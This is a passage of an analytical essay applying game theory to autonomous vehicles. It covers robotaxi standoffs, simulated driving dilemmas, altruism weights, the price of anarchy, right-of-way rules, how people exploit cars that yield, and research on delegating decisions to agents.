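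### Why the cars got stuck

A game of Chicken might explain how the stand-off began, but not why the Waymo stayed where it was. The Waymo's slow advance looks like an attempt to make the Zoox back down. But once the Zoox couldn't reverse any further, the Waymo gained nothing by pressing it, and driving through the space beside it would have been quicker.

Another possibility is that the cars had no convention for deciding which goes first. Suppose a street has room for only one car at a time. Going first is worth 4 to a car and going second is worth 3. If both wait, each gets 1, and if both push forward, each gets 0. This resembles Chicken, but mutual cooperation (R = 1) is worse for a car than cooperating alone (S = 3), so the game isn't a social dilemma. Both cars get more when one goes and the other waits, and their interests conflict only over which goes first.

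If the cars have no way to decide who goes first, the only equilibrium in which both use the same strategy is for each to push forward with probability 1/2. They then get stuck half the time, and each gets an average payoff of 2. If both accepted the result of a coin toss, each would average 3.5.

Cars with the same owner get stuck too. Miami New Times' *Waymo standoff blocks Miami Beach intersection* describes a 21-second video in which two Waymos face each other without moving until one turns right. In IBTimes UK's *Waymo Robotaxis Trigger Traffic Jam on San Francisco Street*, two Waymos bumped slightly while turning around in a dead-end street, and a third stopped in front of them. A worker had to open the door of one car before it backed away. Waymo had nothing to gain from either blockage, so a stand-off does not require rivalry between companies, although rivalry could still have played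 a part in Austin.

The post on 凤凰网 says the cause is a lack of communication, because each car relies on its own sensors and software and can't negotiate with cars of other makes, whereas human drivers settle who goes first with a look or a gesture. This is compatible with the explanation that the cars lack a shared convention, because cars that followed the same rule about who goes first would have less need to negotiate.

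The last possibility is a perception error. World Journal reports an online commenter's suggestion that the Waymo mistook the front of the Zoox for its rear. Zoox vehicles are "bidirectional" (FOX 7 Austin, *'Zoox' self-driving cars to roll out in Austin*), so they can travel with either end in front. The Waymo would then have treated the Zoox as a slow car moving away from it and followed, as in ordinary traffic. That would explain why it stayed so close and did not use the space to the side.

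If World Journal's account is right, this explanation fits the Waymo's behaviour best. But it is a guess by someone who had only seen the video, and little supports it if the Cybercab was the car that reversed. Waymo's records could show whether the guess is right. If it is, the stand-off was a technical fault rather than a social dilemma.

Other encounters in Texas also look more like errors than contests. Alvarez (2026), in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, relays a passenger's account from early November. A Waymo turned right into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with the passenger's Cybercab while a second Waymo came up behind. The news site Infobae describes clips published by Tesla. In one, a Tesla robotaxi stops in its lane because a Waymo has swung too wide on a turn. In another, it brakes at night for a car from Avride, a smaller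 robotaxi company, that has pulled out too close to it. Tesla chose these clips to show that its cars are safe, so they are weak evidence of how often its cars yield or get in the way.

### Yielding and pushing in simulation

Videos don't show what each outcome was worth to the cars, but simulations can. Chen, Di and Li (2023), in *Social Learning for Sequential Driving Dilemmas*, applied the method of Leibo and colleagues to two simple traffic games. They trained a pool of simulated cars, pairing them at random so that each learned from many opponents. Every car had two deep Q-networks, one for a cooperative policy and one for a defecting policy. The reward for training was

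(1 − w) × (reward for the car's own action) + w × (reward for a good social outcome, such as safety)

with a larger w for the cooperative policy than for the defecting one. After training, Chen and colleagues estimated the empirical payoff matrix from 1,000 games for each combination of policies.

The first game was set at an intersection without traffic lights. Each car could see only its own road, and at every step it could move forward one cell or stop. Cars lost reward at every step, to represent travel time, and both lost more if they collided. In the cases that met the conditions for a dilemma, the game was a Prisoner's Dilemma. Other starting positions at the same intersection may not produce a dilemma.

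This result depends on how large the loss from a crash is. The Prisoner's Dilemma requires P > S, which here means that when the other car pushes, a car does better by pushing too and risking a collision than by waiting. That can be true only if the expected loss from a collision is smaller than the loss from waiting. A crash also ends the game, so it saves the cars the time they would have spent on the rest of the trip.

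Suppose that crossing takes 5 steps and each step costs 1. A car that yields to a pushing car waits 3 extra steps, and two yielding cars lose 1 extra step each. If both push, there is an even chance that they collide after 3 steps, at a cost of K each. The average payoff when both push is then

P = ½ × (−5) + ½ × (−3 − K) = −4 − K/2

| Cost of a crash, K | Both yield (R) | Yield alone (S) | Push alone (T) | Both push (P) | Game |
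|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −6 | −8 | −5 | −5 | no dilemma |
| 6 | −6 | −8 | −5 | −7 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 20 | −6 | −8 | −5 | −14 | Chicken |

With these numbers, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma only if K is between 4 and 8. Below 4, the cars lose nothing by both pushing. Above 8, a car does better to wait if the other pushes, which makes the game Chicken. A collision is far worse than a few seconds of delay, so Chicken is the more realistic model wherever pushing carries a serious risk of one. Chicken is also a familiar model in the field, according to the survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025).

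The calculation keeps the policies fixed, but if Chen and colleagues retrained their cars with a larger penalty, even the defecting policy would probably learn to take fewer risks. The reward weights may also have affected the result. If the matrix contains the weighted rewards, as the definitions suggest, a crash counted for less in a defector's total than in a cooperator's, and mutual defection would look better than it was.

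The second game was set on a two-lane highway, where cars could go forward, stop or change lanes. They earned a bonus for forming a platoon, a group of vehicles that travel together behind a leader. This game was not a dilemma, because a car did better by cooperating than by defecting, whether its partner cooperated or defected.

This is largely because the bonus made joining a platoon worthwhile for each car, so there was little conflict between a car's interest and the group's. A real platoon might not reward its members so evenly. If a leader had to slow down to let another car join, and only the car behind saved fuel, the leader would have a reason to refuse. The experiment shows that a well-placed reward can remove a dilemma, but it does not show that highway driving has none.

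Both games involved only two cars at a time and a few possible actions. All the cars learned in the same pool, so the results don't show what happens when two companies' cars have learned separately.

### Giving weight to another driver's time

Changing what a car's software values is one way to make it more cooperative. Driving researchers often do this with social value orientation, an idea from psychology. Demir and colleagues used the term for a penalty on unequal rewards, but in driving research it usually means an angle φ in the formula

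utility = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other driver's reward

A car with an angle of 0° is selfish. At 45°, a car gives its own reward and the other driver's equal weight, and at 90° it counts only the other driver's.

Suppose a car on a highway would lose 2 seconds by slowing down to let another car merge, and the other car would save 6. The first car will slow down if 6 sin φ is greater than 2 cos φ, which is true for any angle above about 18°. A car at 45° would slow down whenever it would lose less time than the other car gained.

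The best-known driving study of this kind is *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (2019) by Wilko Schwarting and colleagues. Their algorithm uses other drivers' movements to estimate each driver's angle, which represents how selfish or altruistic they are, and then predicts what they will do. They tested it on merging and on left turns across oncoming traffic. Including the angle reduced errors in predicting the paths of human drivers by 25%. This figure does not measure how much time a car saves by being altruistic.

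If only one company's cars are altruistic, most of the resulting delay falls on its own passengers. Suppose company A sets its cars to 45° and company B leaves its cars at 0°. In 1,000 merges where one of A's cars could let in one of B's, A's passengers lose 2,000 seconds and B's gain 6,000. Traffic as a whole saves 4,000 seconds, but anyone stuck behind A's cars when they slow down also loses time. When the roles are reversed, B's cars don't let A's in.

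B might even learn to take advantage of this. *Active Altruism Learning and Information Sufficiency for Autonomous Driving* (2021) develops a method for a car to learn how altruistic another driver is. A selfish car could use the same information to identify which vehicles it can safely cut in front of.

Company A can't reciprocate with an ordinary commuter, but its cars can recognise B's robotaxis by their shape and markings, so they could let B's cars merge only for as long as B's cars do the same. Suppose each company's cars need to merge as often as they are asked to yield. Over a pair of merges, one in each role, each company gains 4 seconds if both yield and nothing if neither does. If only one yields, it loses 2 seconds and the other gains 6. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and tit-for-tat makes cooperation worthwhile if the chance of another such pair of merges is at least 1/3. For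 two large fleets in one city, the chance would easily exceed that.

To follow such a policy, A's cars would have to distinguish a selfish car from a cautious one or one that hadn't detected them. If retaliation led to a stand-off, it would also delay A's own passengers and other people on the road.

Altruism also doesn't determine which car goes first. In the narrow street where going first is worth 4 and going second is worth 3, the total is 7 whichever car goes first. Two cars at 45° would both accept waiting, but they would have no more basis than two selfish cars for choosing which one should wait.

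### How much selfish driving can cost

Making automated cars altruistic matters less if selfish cars already share the road fairly efficiently. *How Bad is Selfish Driving?* (Zanardi, Sessa and colleagues, 2022) bounds the price of anarchy in "urban driving games". Each car's total cost in these games is the sum of a personal cost, such as travel time or hard acceleration, and a proximity cost, which rises as other cars come closer.

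One model of driving divides the road into cells, each covering a small area at one moment. A car's planned path uses some of these cells, and the penalty for using a cell rises with the number of cars that use it. Each car also occupies extra layers of cells that extend further around it, so two cars that pass close together share cells even if they don't touch. This makes driving a congestion game, a type of game whose price of anarchy has known limits.

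In the simplest case, the cost of using a cell equals the number of cars in it. Let x be the number of cars that use a cell at an equilibrium, and y the number that would use it under the best possible plan. The total costs are the sums of x² and y² over all the cells. If one car switched from its equilibrium path to its path in the best plan, it would share each cell with at most x others, so the cell would cost it no more than x + 1. No car gains by switching, because this is an equilibrium. Adding this up for every car gives

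Σx² ≤ Σy(x + 1)

For whole numbers, y(x + 1) is never more than (5/3)y² + (1/3)x². Substituting this gives (2/3)Σx² ≤ (5/3)Σy², so the equilibrium total, Σx², is at most 2.5 times the best plan's total, Σy².

Personal costs lower the limit. Suppose every car's personal cost is at least α times its proximity cost, both at equilibrium and under the best plan. The formula of Zanardi and colleagues then simplifies to

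(5 + 3α)/(2 + 3α)

This limit is 2.5 when α is 0, 1.6 when α is 1 and about 1.27 when α is 3. The more a driver's cost depends on its own choices, the less harm others can do. If the cost of a cell instead rises with the square of the number of cars, the limit without personal costs is about 9.6. Zanardi and colleagues expect the first case to be closer to real driving, because a few more cars nearby should have only a limited effect on a driver's risk.

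They also trained cars by reinforcement learning in simulated intersections and merges. In some runs each car learned from its own reward, and in others a single policy controlled all the cars. The table shows the price of anarchy they observed.

| Number of cars | Intersection | Merging |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.28 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 1.22 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 1.18 | 1.27 |

In the two-car merge, moving from the worst selfish outcome to the best outcome would have cut the total cost by 29%. Altruism could have achieved roughly that much at most, since two cars that fully weighed each other's costs would both aim for that best outcome. The true ratios may be higher, because each figure comes from only five to ten training runs, which may have missed worse equilibria.

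The theoretical limit has stricter assumptions than the experiments. Each car must commit to its whole path in advance, so it can't react to what the others do. Cars can affect each other only through distance. The cars must also have reached an equilibrium.

This last assumption matters most for robotaxis from different companies. Zanardi and colleagues found that separate training runs produced different "driving cultures", in which cars crossed the intersection in different orders. Each culture worked well among the cars that had learned it. If one company's cars had learned that the car on the left goes first and another's had learned the opposite, both might go or both might wait. The limit wouldn't apply there, because the cars wouldn't be at an equilibrium.

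### Rules, signals and messages

A traffic rule can solve this problem by naming the car that goes first. *Hierarchical Game-Based Multi-Agent Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) builds such a rule into a car's payoffs at a stop sign, where each car chooses to go or yield:

J = βJˢ + (1 − β)Jʳ

Here Jˢ measures safety, Jʳ is a reward for obeying the traffic rule, and β sets the balance between them.

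As an example, Jˢ can take the payoffs from the earlier game of Chicken (R = 3, S = 1, T = 4, P = 0), with obeying the rule worth 2 and β set to 0.5. For the car with priority, going is then worth 3 if the other car yields and 1 if it goes, while yielding is worth 1.5 and 0.5 in the same two cases. For the car without priority, yielding is worth 2.5 if the other car yields and 1.5 if it goes, while going is worth 2 and 0. Whatever the other does, the car with priority does better by going and the car without it does better by yielding, so they no longer get in each other's way.

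A right-of-way rule can help even if a company doesn't value following it for its own sake. In Chicken, a car that expects the other to go does better by yielding, so neither car gains by breaking a rule that it expects the other to follow. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the car that should yield does better by pushing ahead, so a rule works only if breaking it brings a large enough fine or other penalty.

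The rule also has to cover the situation. A rule that the car with an obstacle on its side gives way doesn't settle who goes first on a street with parked cars on both sides. It also doesn't help a car that mistakes the front of another vehicle for the rear.

Two cars can also use the same rule and still disagree about how it applies. *Active Altruism Learning and Information Sufficiency for Autonomous Driving* proposes that each car calculate the payoff table from published criteria for who is responsible for an accident. Cars from different makers could then arrive at the same table without exchanging messages. But cars still have no clear way to resolve some conflicts without communicating, and the paper recommends avoiding those situations.

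Signals such as flashing lights could help to resolve standoffs. If the main aim of both cars is to avoid getting stuck, both benefit from signaling honestly and trusting each other's signals. Signals are less reliable in Chicken, where each car benefits if the other expects it to go, so both might signal that they are about to go. Carmakers would also have to agree on what each signal means, since a flash of the headlights can mean "go ahead" or "I'm coming through".

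Messages between vehicles can carry more detail. SAE International, the engineering body that defines the levels of driving automation, describes four classes of cooperation in its standard J3216. In the first class, vehicles share information such as their position. In the second they also share what they intend to do, and in the third they negotiate a plan. In the fourth, a vehicle follows instructions from another party, such as a traffic authority.

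Even the first two classes might have helped in Austin. A message from the Zoox that it was facing the Waymo and reversing would have corrected any confusion about its direction. A further message that it had run out of room would have made clear that waiting was pointless. The third class would let cars agree on something like the coin toss, which raised each car's average from 2 to 3.5 in the narrow-street example.

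But messages don't remove a conflict of interest. A car could falsely report that it had no room to reverse, so that others always gave way. Other cars could check some claims with their own sensors, and a company whose cars often sent false reports would lose the trust of companies it dealt with every day. A coin toss would also need a method that neither company could rig.

Waymo, Zoox and Tesla don't appear to have a shared protocol for right of way in 2026. The post on 凤凰网 says their cars can't communicate with one another, but it cites no evidence from the companies. None of the other reports of these encounters mentions a shared protocol.

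Austin can't set a rule on which robotaxi gives way, because Texas barred its cities from regulating automated vehicles in 2017, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Such a rule would have to come from the state. The state's new rules require companies to register, prepare emergency plans with local law enforcement and take part in a public engagement portal, according to Texas Public Radio, but none of these duties covers how one company's car should get past another's. The companies could agree on a convention themselves, and they would have little reason to break it on a street with room for only one car.

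## How people respond to cars that yield

Rules and messages can help automated cars get past one another, but humans drive most of the vehicles a robotaxi meets. Once drivers notice that a robotaxi always brakes, they can push in front of it at little risk. Automation may also change how people treat each other, because drivers whose cars prevent crashes have less need to give way.

### Pushing in on a one-lane bridge

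*Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) used an online game to test whether people take advantage of a cautious car. A participant and a simulated self-driving car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. Whichever started closer had the right of way, and each participant started closer in half of the 20 rounds. Participants earned 13 cents per round, minus 1 cent for every two seconds they took to get across.

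For 18 of the participants, the car always followed a cautious policy. It waited if it had started further away, and it backed off the bridge if the participant drove on out of turn. Cooper and colleagues counted it as bullying when a participant forced the car back and finished first, or blocked it until the round ended after 26 seconds. Sixteen of the 18 bullied the car, all of them more than once. They generally knew they were driving unfairly. Only 32% of this group described their own driving as fair, while 91% said the car's was.

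One player has to wait in every round, so whether the game is a social dilemma depends on the players' policies for the whole session. In the simplified version that Cooper and colleagues used for their calculations, a player earns about 12 cents for crossing first and 10 for crossing second. If both players respect the right of way, they average 11 cents each. If one always pushes in and the other respects the right of way, the first earns 12 cents and the second slightly less than 10, because it also has to reverse. If both always push in, neither crosses before time runs out and both earn nothing. These payoffs make the game Chicken, and the cautious car is the player that always gives way.

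### The price of deterrence

For another 37 participants, the car used a form of tit-for-tat. If a participant bullied it, the car punished that participant in the next round, and otherwise it drove cautiously. The harshest punishment would have been to block the bridge indefinitely, but then the car would never get across either. Cooper and colleagues instead looked for the punishment that cost the car least. They call it a Stackelberg punishment, after a model in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower chooses the best response. The car chooses its policy π to

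maximise V₁(π, M(π)) subject to V₂(π, M(π)) ≤ θ

Here M(π) is the participant's best response to π, V₁ and V₂ are the payoffs of the car and the participant, and θ is a cap on the participant's payoff. The algorithm works backwards from every possible ending of the game. At each point it keeps only the policies that give the car the highest payoff for each payoff the participant might receive.

Without a cap on the participant's earnings, the car does best by always going first, even when it doesn't have the right of way. To keep those earnings below 10 cents, the car must also drive slowly on the bridge. Cooper and colleagues set the cap at 2 cents, which made the car block the participant for 18 seconds before finishing its crossing. The car also honked throughout the punishment round.

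Of the 31 participants in the punishment group who bullied the car at least once, 17 did so again, compared with all 16 in the other group. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0016). More than half of the punished participants still pushed in again, but most stopped after a few rounds. Honking may account for part of the effect, because the experiment didn't test it separately from the delay. In informal trials without the horn, people didn't understand why the car behaved as it did.

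The calculation gives the cheapest way to limit a participant to 2 cents, but it doesn't show that the cap has to be that low. By the above estimates, a participant gains about 2 cents by pushing in and loses about 9 in the next round, so a shorter delay might have worked as well.

On a real road, the punishment would have to be much harsher, because the car might never meet the same driver again. If the chance of another meeting is 1 in 1,000, the threat deters a self-interested driver only if the punishment is more than 1,000 times as large as the gain. The 2-cent gain corresponds to 4 seconds, so the car would have to block the driver for over an hour. A fleet meets the same drivers more often, but its cars usually can't tell them apart.

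Even an 18-second block would delay the car's passenger and everyone queuing behind, possibly including an ambulance. Traffic codes commonly forbid drivers from obstructing others without good reason, and many allow the horn only as a warning. A company couldn't present the block as a mistake, because its software would contain the instruction. Cooper and colleagues rule out punishments such as deliberate crashes, but they leave open how their method would work alongside a real car's safety features. The method would also be hard to compute. Even the simplified game, with four positions for each car and ten moves each, had 2.6 million nodes, and no efficient method is known for games with simultaneous moves or chance.

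### Why people take advantage of machines

The bridge game doesn't show that people treat machines worse than they treat each other, because people also push in front of other people. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) compared how people treat the two. In four experiments, about 1,000 people played a single round of a game for money, some with another person and others with an AI agent. Participants knew which kind of partner they had. The agent cooperated as often as people had in the same game.

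One experiment used the Trust game. The first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player can then give both players 70 points or take 100 and leave the first player with none. The other experiments used the three standard dilemmas.

| Game | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI agent | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected an AI agent to cooperate |
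|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

People expected roughly the same behaviour from the agents as from other people, so distrust doesn't explain why they cooperated less with the agents. The largest gap in cooperation came in the Trust game, where the second player already knew that the first had cooperated. In the Stag Hunt, where a player gains nothing by exploiting a cooperator, the gap was small enough to be due to chance. Karpus and colleagues conclude that people are more willing to exploit a machine than a person when they benefit from it. They also report that participants felt guilty about exploiting people but not about exploiting agents. If so, convincing drivers that robotaxis are cooperative won't stop them from exploiting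 the cars, because drivers may already expect cooperation and take advantage of it.

The effect may depend on where people live. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai et al., 2025) repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan and compared the results with the earlier ones from the United States. In the Trust game, 66% of Japanese second players cooperated with a person and 56% with an agent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the figures were 41% and 42%. Japanese participants who exploited an agent rated their guilt at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 among Americans.

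The data do not fully support the claim in the paper's abstract that exploitation of machines is absent in Japan. Among Japanese participants who knew or expected that their partner would cooperate, 61% cooperated with agents and 69% with people. The gap could be due to chance or to a small real effect. There is better evidence that the effect is weaker in Japan than in the United States. However, *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* (de Melo and Terada, 2019) had found a bias against machines in both countries. The bias shrank when the machine had a virtual face that matched the participant's culture, and it disappeared when a machine from the other culture expressed joy after cooperation.

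People also treat a machine better if they know that a person benefits from its success, according to an experiment with 1,198 participants in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023). The paper also reviews the instructions given in earlier experiments. These differed widely in how they described the machine's payoffs, which may explain some of the disagreement between studies. A driver might therefore be more considerate towards a robotaxi with a visible passenger than towards an empty one, though this experiment didn't involve cars.

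How much people cooperate with a machine also depends on how it behaves. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* uses "machine penalty" to mean the gap between how much people cooperate with each other and with machines. The paper reports that agents built on language models closed this gap when they acted fairly, but not when they acted selfishly or altruistically. This suggests that a car that always yields to other drivers may get less cooperation than one that also takes its turn.

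If drivers routinely refuse to let automated cars in, many other road users could suffer. In LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, the philosopher Ophelia Deroy, a co-author of both of Karpus's studies, warns that the excluded cars would create traffic jams.

It is hard to tell from traffic recordings how often people take advantage of cars that yield. Chung and colleagues found no dilemma between a human driver and a Waymo. But if a car yields because it is programmed to, their method may record it as preferring to yield, even if the other driver is taking advantage of it.

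### How much a car should give way

A company could respond to exploitation by making its cars yield less often. Whether this helps depends on what happens when neither driver yields. In a 2025 study, Karpus and colleagues give the example of a broken-down truck that leaves just enough room for two oncoming cars to pass if both slow down. If one driver pushes on, the other has to brake, and if both push on, both have to stop. They describe this as a Prisoner's Dilemma. But if a stand-off is worse for a driver than giving way, the game is Chicken, and a car that refuses to yield risks the worst outcome for both drivers.

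Shapira and Azaria (2021), in *A Socially Aware Reinforcement Learning Agent for The Single Track Road Problem*, tested several policies with people in a simpler game. Two players start at opposite ends of a one-lane road six squares long. Either can move into a space beside the road to let the other pass, but can't advance while there. Each player gets 30 points for reaching the far end and loses 1 point per step. If they collide, both players lose 100 points and the game ends. The 446 people who completed the experiment each played one game against one automated agent. The table shows average scores.

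| Agent's policy | Agent's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|
| Always advance | −16.3 | −18.4 |
| Give way whenever a collision is possible | −2.3 | −0.9 |
| Maximise its own expected score | −5.3 | −6.0 |
| Give both players' scores equal weight | −2.4 | −4.1 |
| Give 87% of the weight to the person's score | 15.9 | 17.1 |

The penalty for a collision is so large that these averages mostly reflect how often the players collided. The agent that always advanced did badly because many people didn't get out of its way. Giving way also carried some risk, because both players could leave the road, return at the same moment and collide.

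The last three agents planned their moves with a model of human behaviour based on the share of earlier players who had chosen each action in each situation. The model was not accurate enough for the selfish agent, which scored −5.3 instead of the predicted 14.5. Shapira and Azaria argue that people act in their own interest more than the model predicts, so an agent that gives weight to people's interests is better prepared for what they do.

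They set the agent's weight on its own score with the formula

β = (1 − ρ)/2

where ρ is the correlation between the two players' scores in earlier games. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, ρ is −1, β is 1 and the agent considers only itself. Here β was 0.13, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.74. The scores rose and fell together mainly because both players lose heavily in a collision.

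However, an agent that considered only the other player (β = 0) moved off the road and stayed there, because that was the surest way not to delay the person. The results come from one small game, and a few extra collisions can change an average a lot, so the exact weight of 87% is unlikely to apply elsewhere.

Each participant in this experiment played only once, so none could learn to exploit the considerate agent. In the bridge game, participants usually took a few rounds to discover that the car would back off. A car that gives most of the weight to the other driver's interests may therefore do well among strangers but badly with commuters who meet the same fleet every day.

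### When the car prevents the crash

Automation can also affect how drivers treat each other. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, recruited 300 people to drive small robot cars over the internet in pairs, each seeing the road through a camera on their car. In each of ten rounds, the two cars started at opposite ends of a single lane and drove towards each other. A driver could leave the road to let the other pass, but this cut the car's speed by 75%. Drivers earned up to $1.50 per round, depending on how fast they reached the other end.

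The main experiment had 120 pairs of drivers, divided equally among eight conditions. Some drivers had only a warning when another car was near. Others had automatic braking, which stopped the car once before a collision, automatic steering, which swerved it off the road at the last moment, or both. Half of the pairs in each group could also send two messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!". Shirado and colleagues measured how often one driver gave way while the other went straight, and how often this was part of taking turns.

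| Assistance | One driver gave way, no messages | Took turns, no messages | Took turns, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 48.6% | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 4.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | similar to braking alone | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Automatic braking slowed the cars as they approached each other, which gave drivers more time to work out for themselves who should go first. With automatic steering, drivers sped up and mostly let the system swerve for them. When both did this, both cars left the road and nobody used the clear lane. Drivers with automatic steering sent at least one message in only 15.3% of cases, compared with 42.3% under manual control, and they had often passed each other before a message could arrive.

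Shirado and colleagues explain the result by a change in payoffs. Let b be the value of an unobstructed trip, c the cost of choosing to swerve, and c* the cost of an automatic swerve. With b = 10, c = 4 and c* = 3, a driver gets the following from one round:

| Driver's choice | Other driver goes straight | Other driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, manual control | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight, automatic steering | 7 | 10 |
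| Swerve | 6 | 6 |

Under manual control, a driver who expects the other to go straight does better by swerving. With automatic steering, going straight is better whatever the other does. A single round of this new game isn't a Prisoner's Dilemma, although Shirado and colleagues call the game one, because two drivers who both swerve get 6 each, less than the 7 each they get if both go straight. Drivers who both go straight every round do worse only in comparison with taking turns, which gives each driver 10 in one round and 6 in the next, or 8 on average.

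The label fits better if the choice is between policies for the whole session. Suppose one driver goes straight every other round while the other always goes straight. With automatic steering, the driver who always goes straight gets 10 and 7 in alternate rounds, and the other gets 6 and 7.

| Control | Both take turns (R) | Take turns alone (S) | Always go straight alone (T) | Both always go straight (P) |
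|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 8 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Automatic steering | 8 | 6.5 | 8.5 | 7 |

The second row is a Prisoner's Dilemma with both greed and fear. In the first row, a driver has no reason to stop taking turns, because doing so leads to a crash every second round. So with these numbers, automatic steering creates a dilemma between the two policies by removing the penalty for a crash. This holds only if c* is between c/2 and c. If an automatic swerve reduces a driver's payoff by less than half as much as a deliberate one, two drivers who always go straight do better than two who take turns.

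Participants' earnings suggest that the actual cost may have been that low. Among drivers who could send messages, those with automatic steering earned an average of 65.4 cents per round, compared with 55.8 cents under manual control. They also earned more than drivers in other conditions who successfully took turns. The comparison isn't exact, because the formulas leave out time lost by slowing down to negotiate, but there is no sign in the experiment that automatic steering reduced earnings. Drivers did lose the habit of taking turns, which may have value of its own. Regardless of how much they earned, drivers were more satisfied with partners who gave way.

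The results for combined braking and steering are better evidence of harm. The cars stopped once and then swerved at low speed, so c* was greater than c, and drivers would have earned the most by taking turns. They took turns in only 5.3% of rounds, even when they could send messages. Because they knew they couldn't crash head-on, they kept driving straight and lost time to the automatic stop and slow swerve.

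Shirado and colleagues also inferred how selfish each driver was from how far they stayed on the road. By this measure, drivers acted purely in their own interest 13.6% of the time under manual control and 79.3% of the time with automatic steering. Their values may not have changed, since someone who would give way to prevent a crash has less reason to do so if the car will prevent it anyway.

Another 30 pairs switched between manual control and automatic steering after five rounds. Drivers who gained automatic steering soon stopped giving way, but those who lost it did not start giving way significantly more often. A habit of driving straight can therefore persist for at least five rounds after drivers lose automatic steering. Only 15 pairs made each switch, and the experiment was too short to show whether the habit would last for weeks.

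In all these conditions, both drivers had the same equipment and knew it. Someone driving an ordinary car who meets a robotaxi has no automatic steering but may rely on the robotaxi to avoid a collision. If the robotaxi swerves early, the person gets 10 for going straight and 6 for swerving, which is an even stronger incentive to go straight than when both cars have automatic steering.

### Instructing a machine in advance

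People may cooperate more when they decide before a trip how a car should behave. *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2019) compares people who drove in a social dilemma with people who programmed an automated vehicle to act for them. Those who programmed a vehicle cooperated more, in experiments with 1,225 participants, according to the Army Research Laboratory's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* (2019). The researchers attribute this to people paying less attention to short-term selfish rewards when they plan ahead.

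Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* adds that the effect persisted when people could reprogram their vehicles during the game and also appeared in an abstract dilemma without vehicles. Participants adjusted their programs according to how others behaved, so the result doesn't show they would keep cooperating with someone who exploited them.

Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2021), in *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas*, studied larger groups. Six players each start with 40 units and can pay 0, 2 or 4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches 120, they keep what they have left. If it doesn't, they have a 90% chance of losing everything.

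If all six pay 2 each round, they reach the target and keep 20 each. If one player pays nothing while the others still pay 2, the fund ends at 100, short of the target, and that player has a 10% chance of keeping 40, worth 4 on average. As in a Stag Hunt, a player therefore does worse by breaking mutual cooperation, unless the others pay extra to make up the difference.

Eight of 12 groups that played for themselves reached the target, as did 13 of 15 that chose from five ready-made agents and 7 of 8 that set their own agents' rules. With so few groups, the differences could easily be due to chance, and the groups that played for themselves came from an earlier experiment. Most people who had used an agent said they would rather play for themselves next time, although more of those who had set the rules were willing to use one again.

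In another 16 groups, three people played alongside three agents taken from successful groups. These mixed groups were no more successful than all-human groups. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, the published version of the study, adds that people in the successful mixed groups contributed more in the early rounds. In the mixed groups that failed, 80% of the people thought that humans had contributed more than the agents, but the agents had contributed slightly more.

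In these experiments, the people whose money was at stake chose the policy, whereas robotaxi passengers usually can't because the company sets it for the whole fleet. In the Army Research Laboratory release, de Melo says he expects manufacturers, governments and other parties with competing interests to share decisions about how automated vehicles behave. He also cites research on life-and-death choices in which people wanted other people's cars to save as many lives as possible but their own to protect its driver. Companies competing for passengers may find that customers similarly want every other car to be courteous but their own to arrive first.

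## Smoothing traffic jams with a few controlled cars

Other drivers can take advantage of a car that yields, but a driver who can't overtake has to go at the speed of the car ahead. In dense traffic, one car can therefore change the way many people drive, whether or not they want to cooperate. Engineers have used this to weaken stop-and-go waves, first on a test track and then on a busy motorway.

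### How a jam forms without an obstacle

A stop-and-go wave is a stretch of slow traffic that travels backwards along a road as cars brake at the back and speed up at the front. It can start without an accident or a bottleneck. For example, one driver in a lane of cars travelling at 7 metres per second might slow to 6. If the driver behind reacts a second late, the gap shrinks by a metre, and that driver has to go slower than 6 to restore it. The next driver sees a larger drop in speed and brakes harder. If each driver slows by 20% more than the one ahead, the initial drop of 1 metre per second grows to 6.2 by the tenth car back, and the eleventh has to stop.

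Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, give a model of this behaviour:

acceleration = a × (speed of car ahead − own speed)/(distance)² + b × [V(distance) − own speed]

V is the speed that suits a given distance from the car ahead, and a and b set how strongly the driver reacts. If all the cars are equally spaced and moving at the speed V for that spacing, both terms are zero and nobody speeds up or slows down. In congested traffic this balance is unstable, so small disturbances grow into jams. A Japanese experiment published in 2008 produced such jams with 22 cars on a circular track 230 metres long (described in Fortune, 2022).

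### One car on a ring

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, repeated the experiment with 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre ring. A computer could control one car's speed while a person steered. The researchers told the other drivers to drive as if in rush hour, not to overtake, and to catch up whenever a gap opened, so that they would not smooth out the waves themselves.

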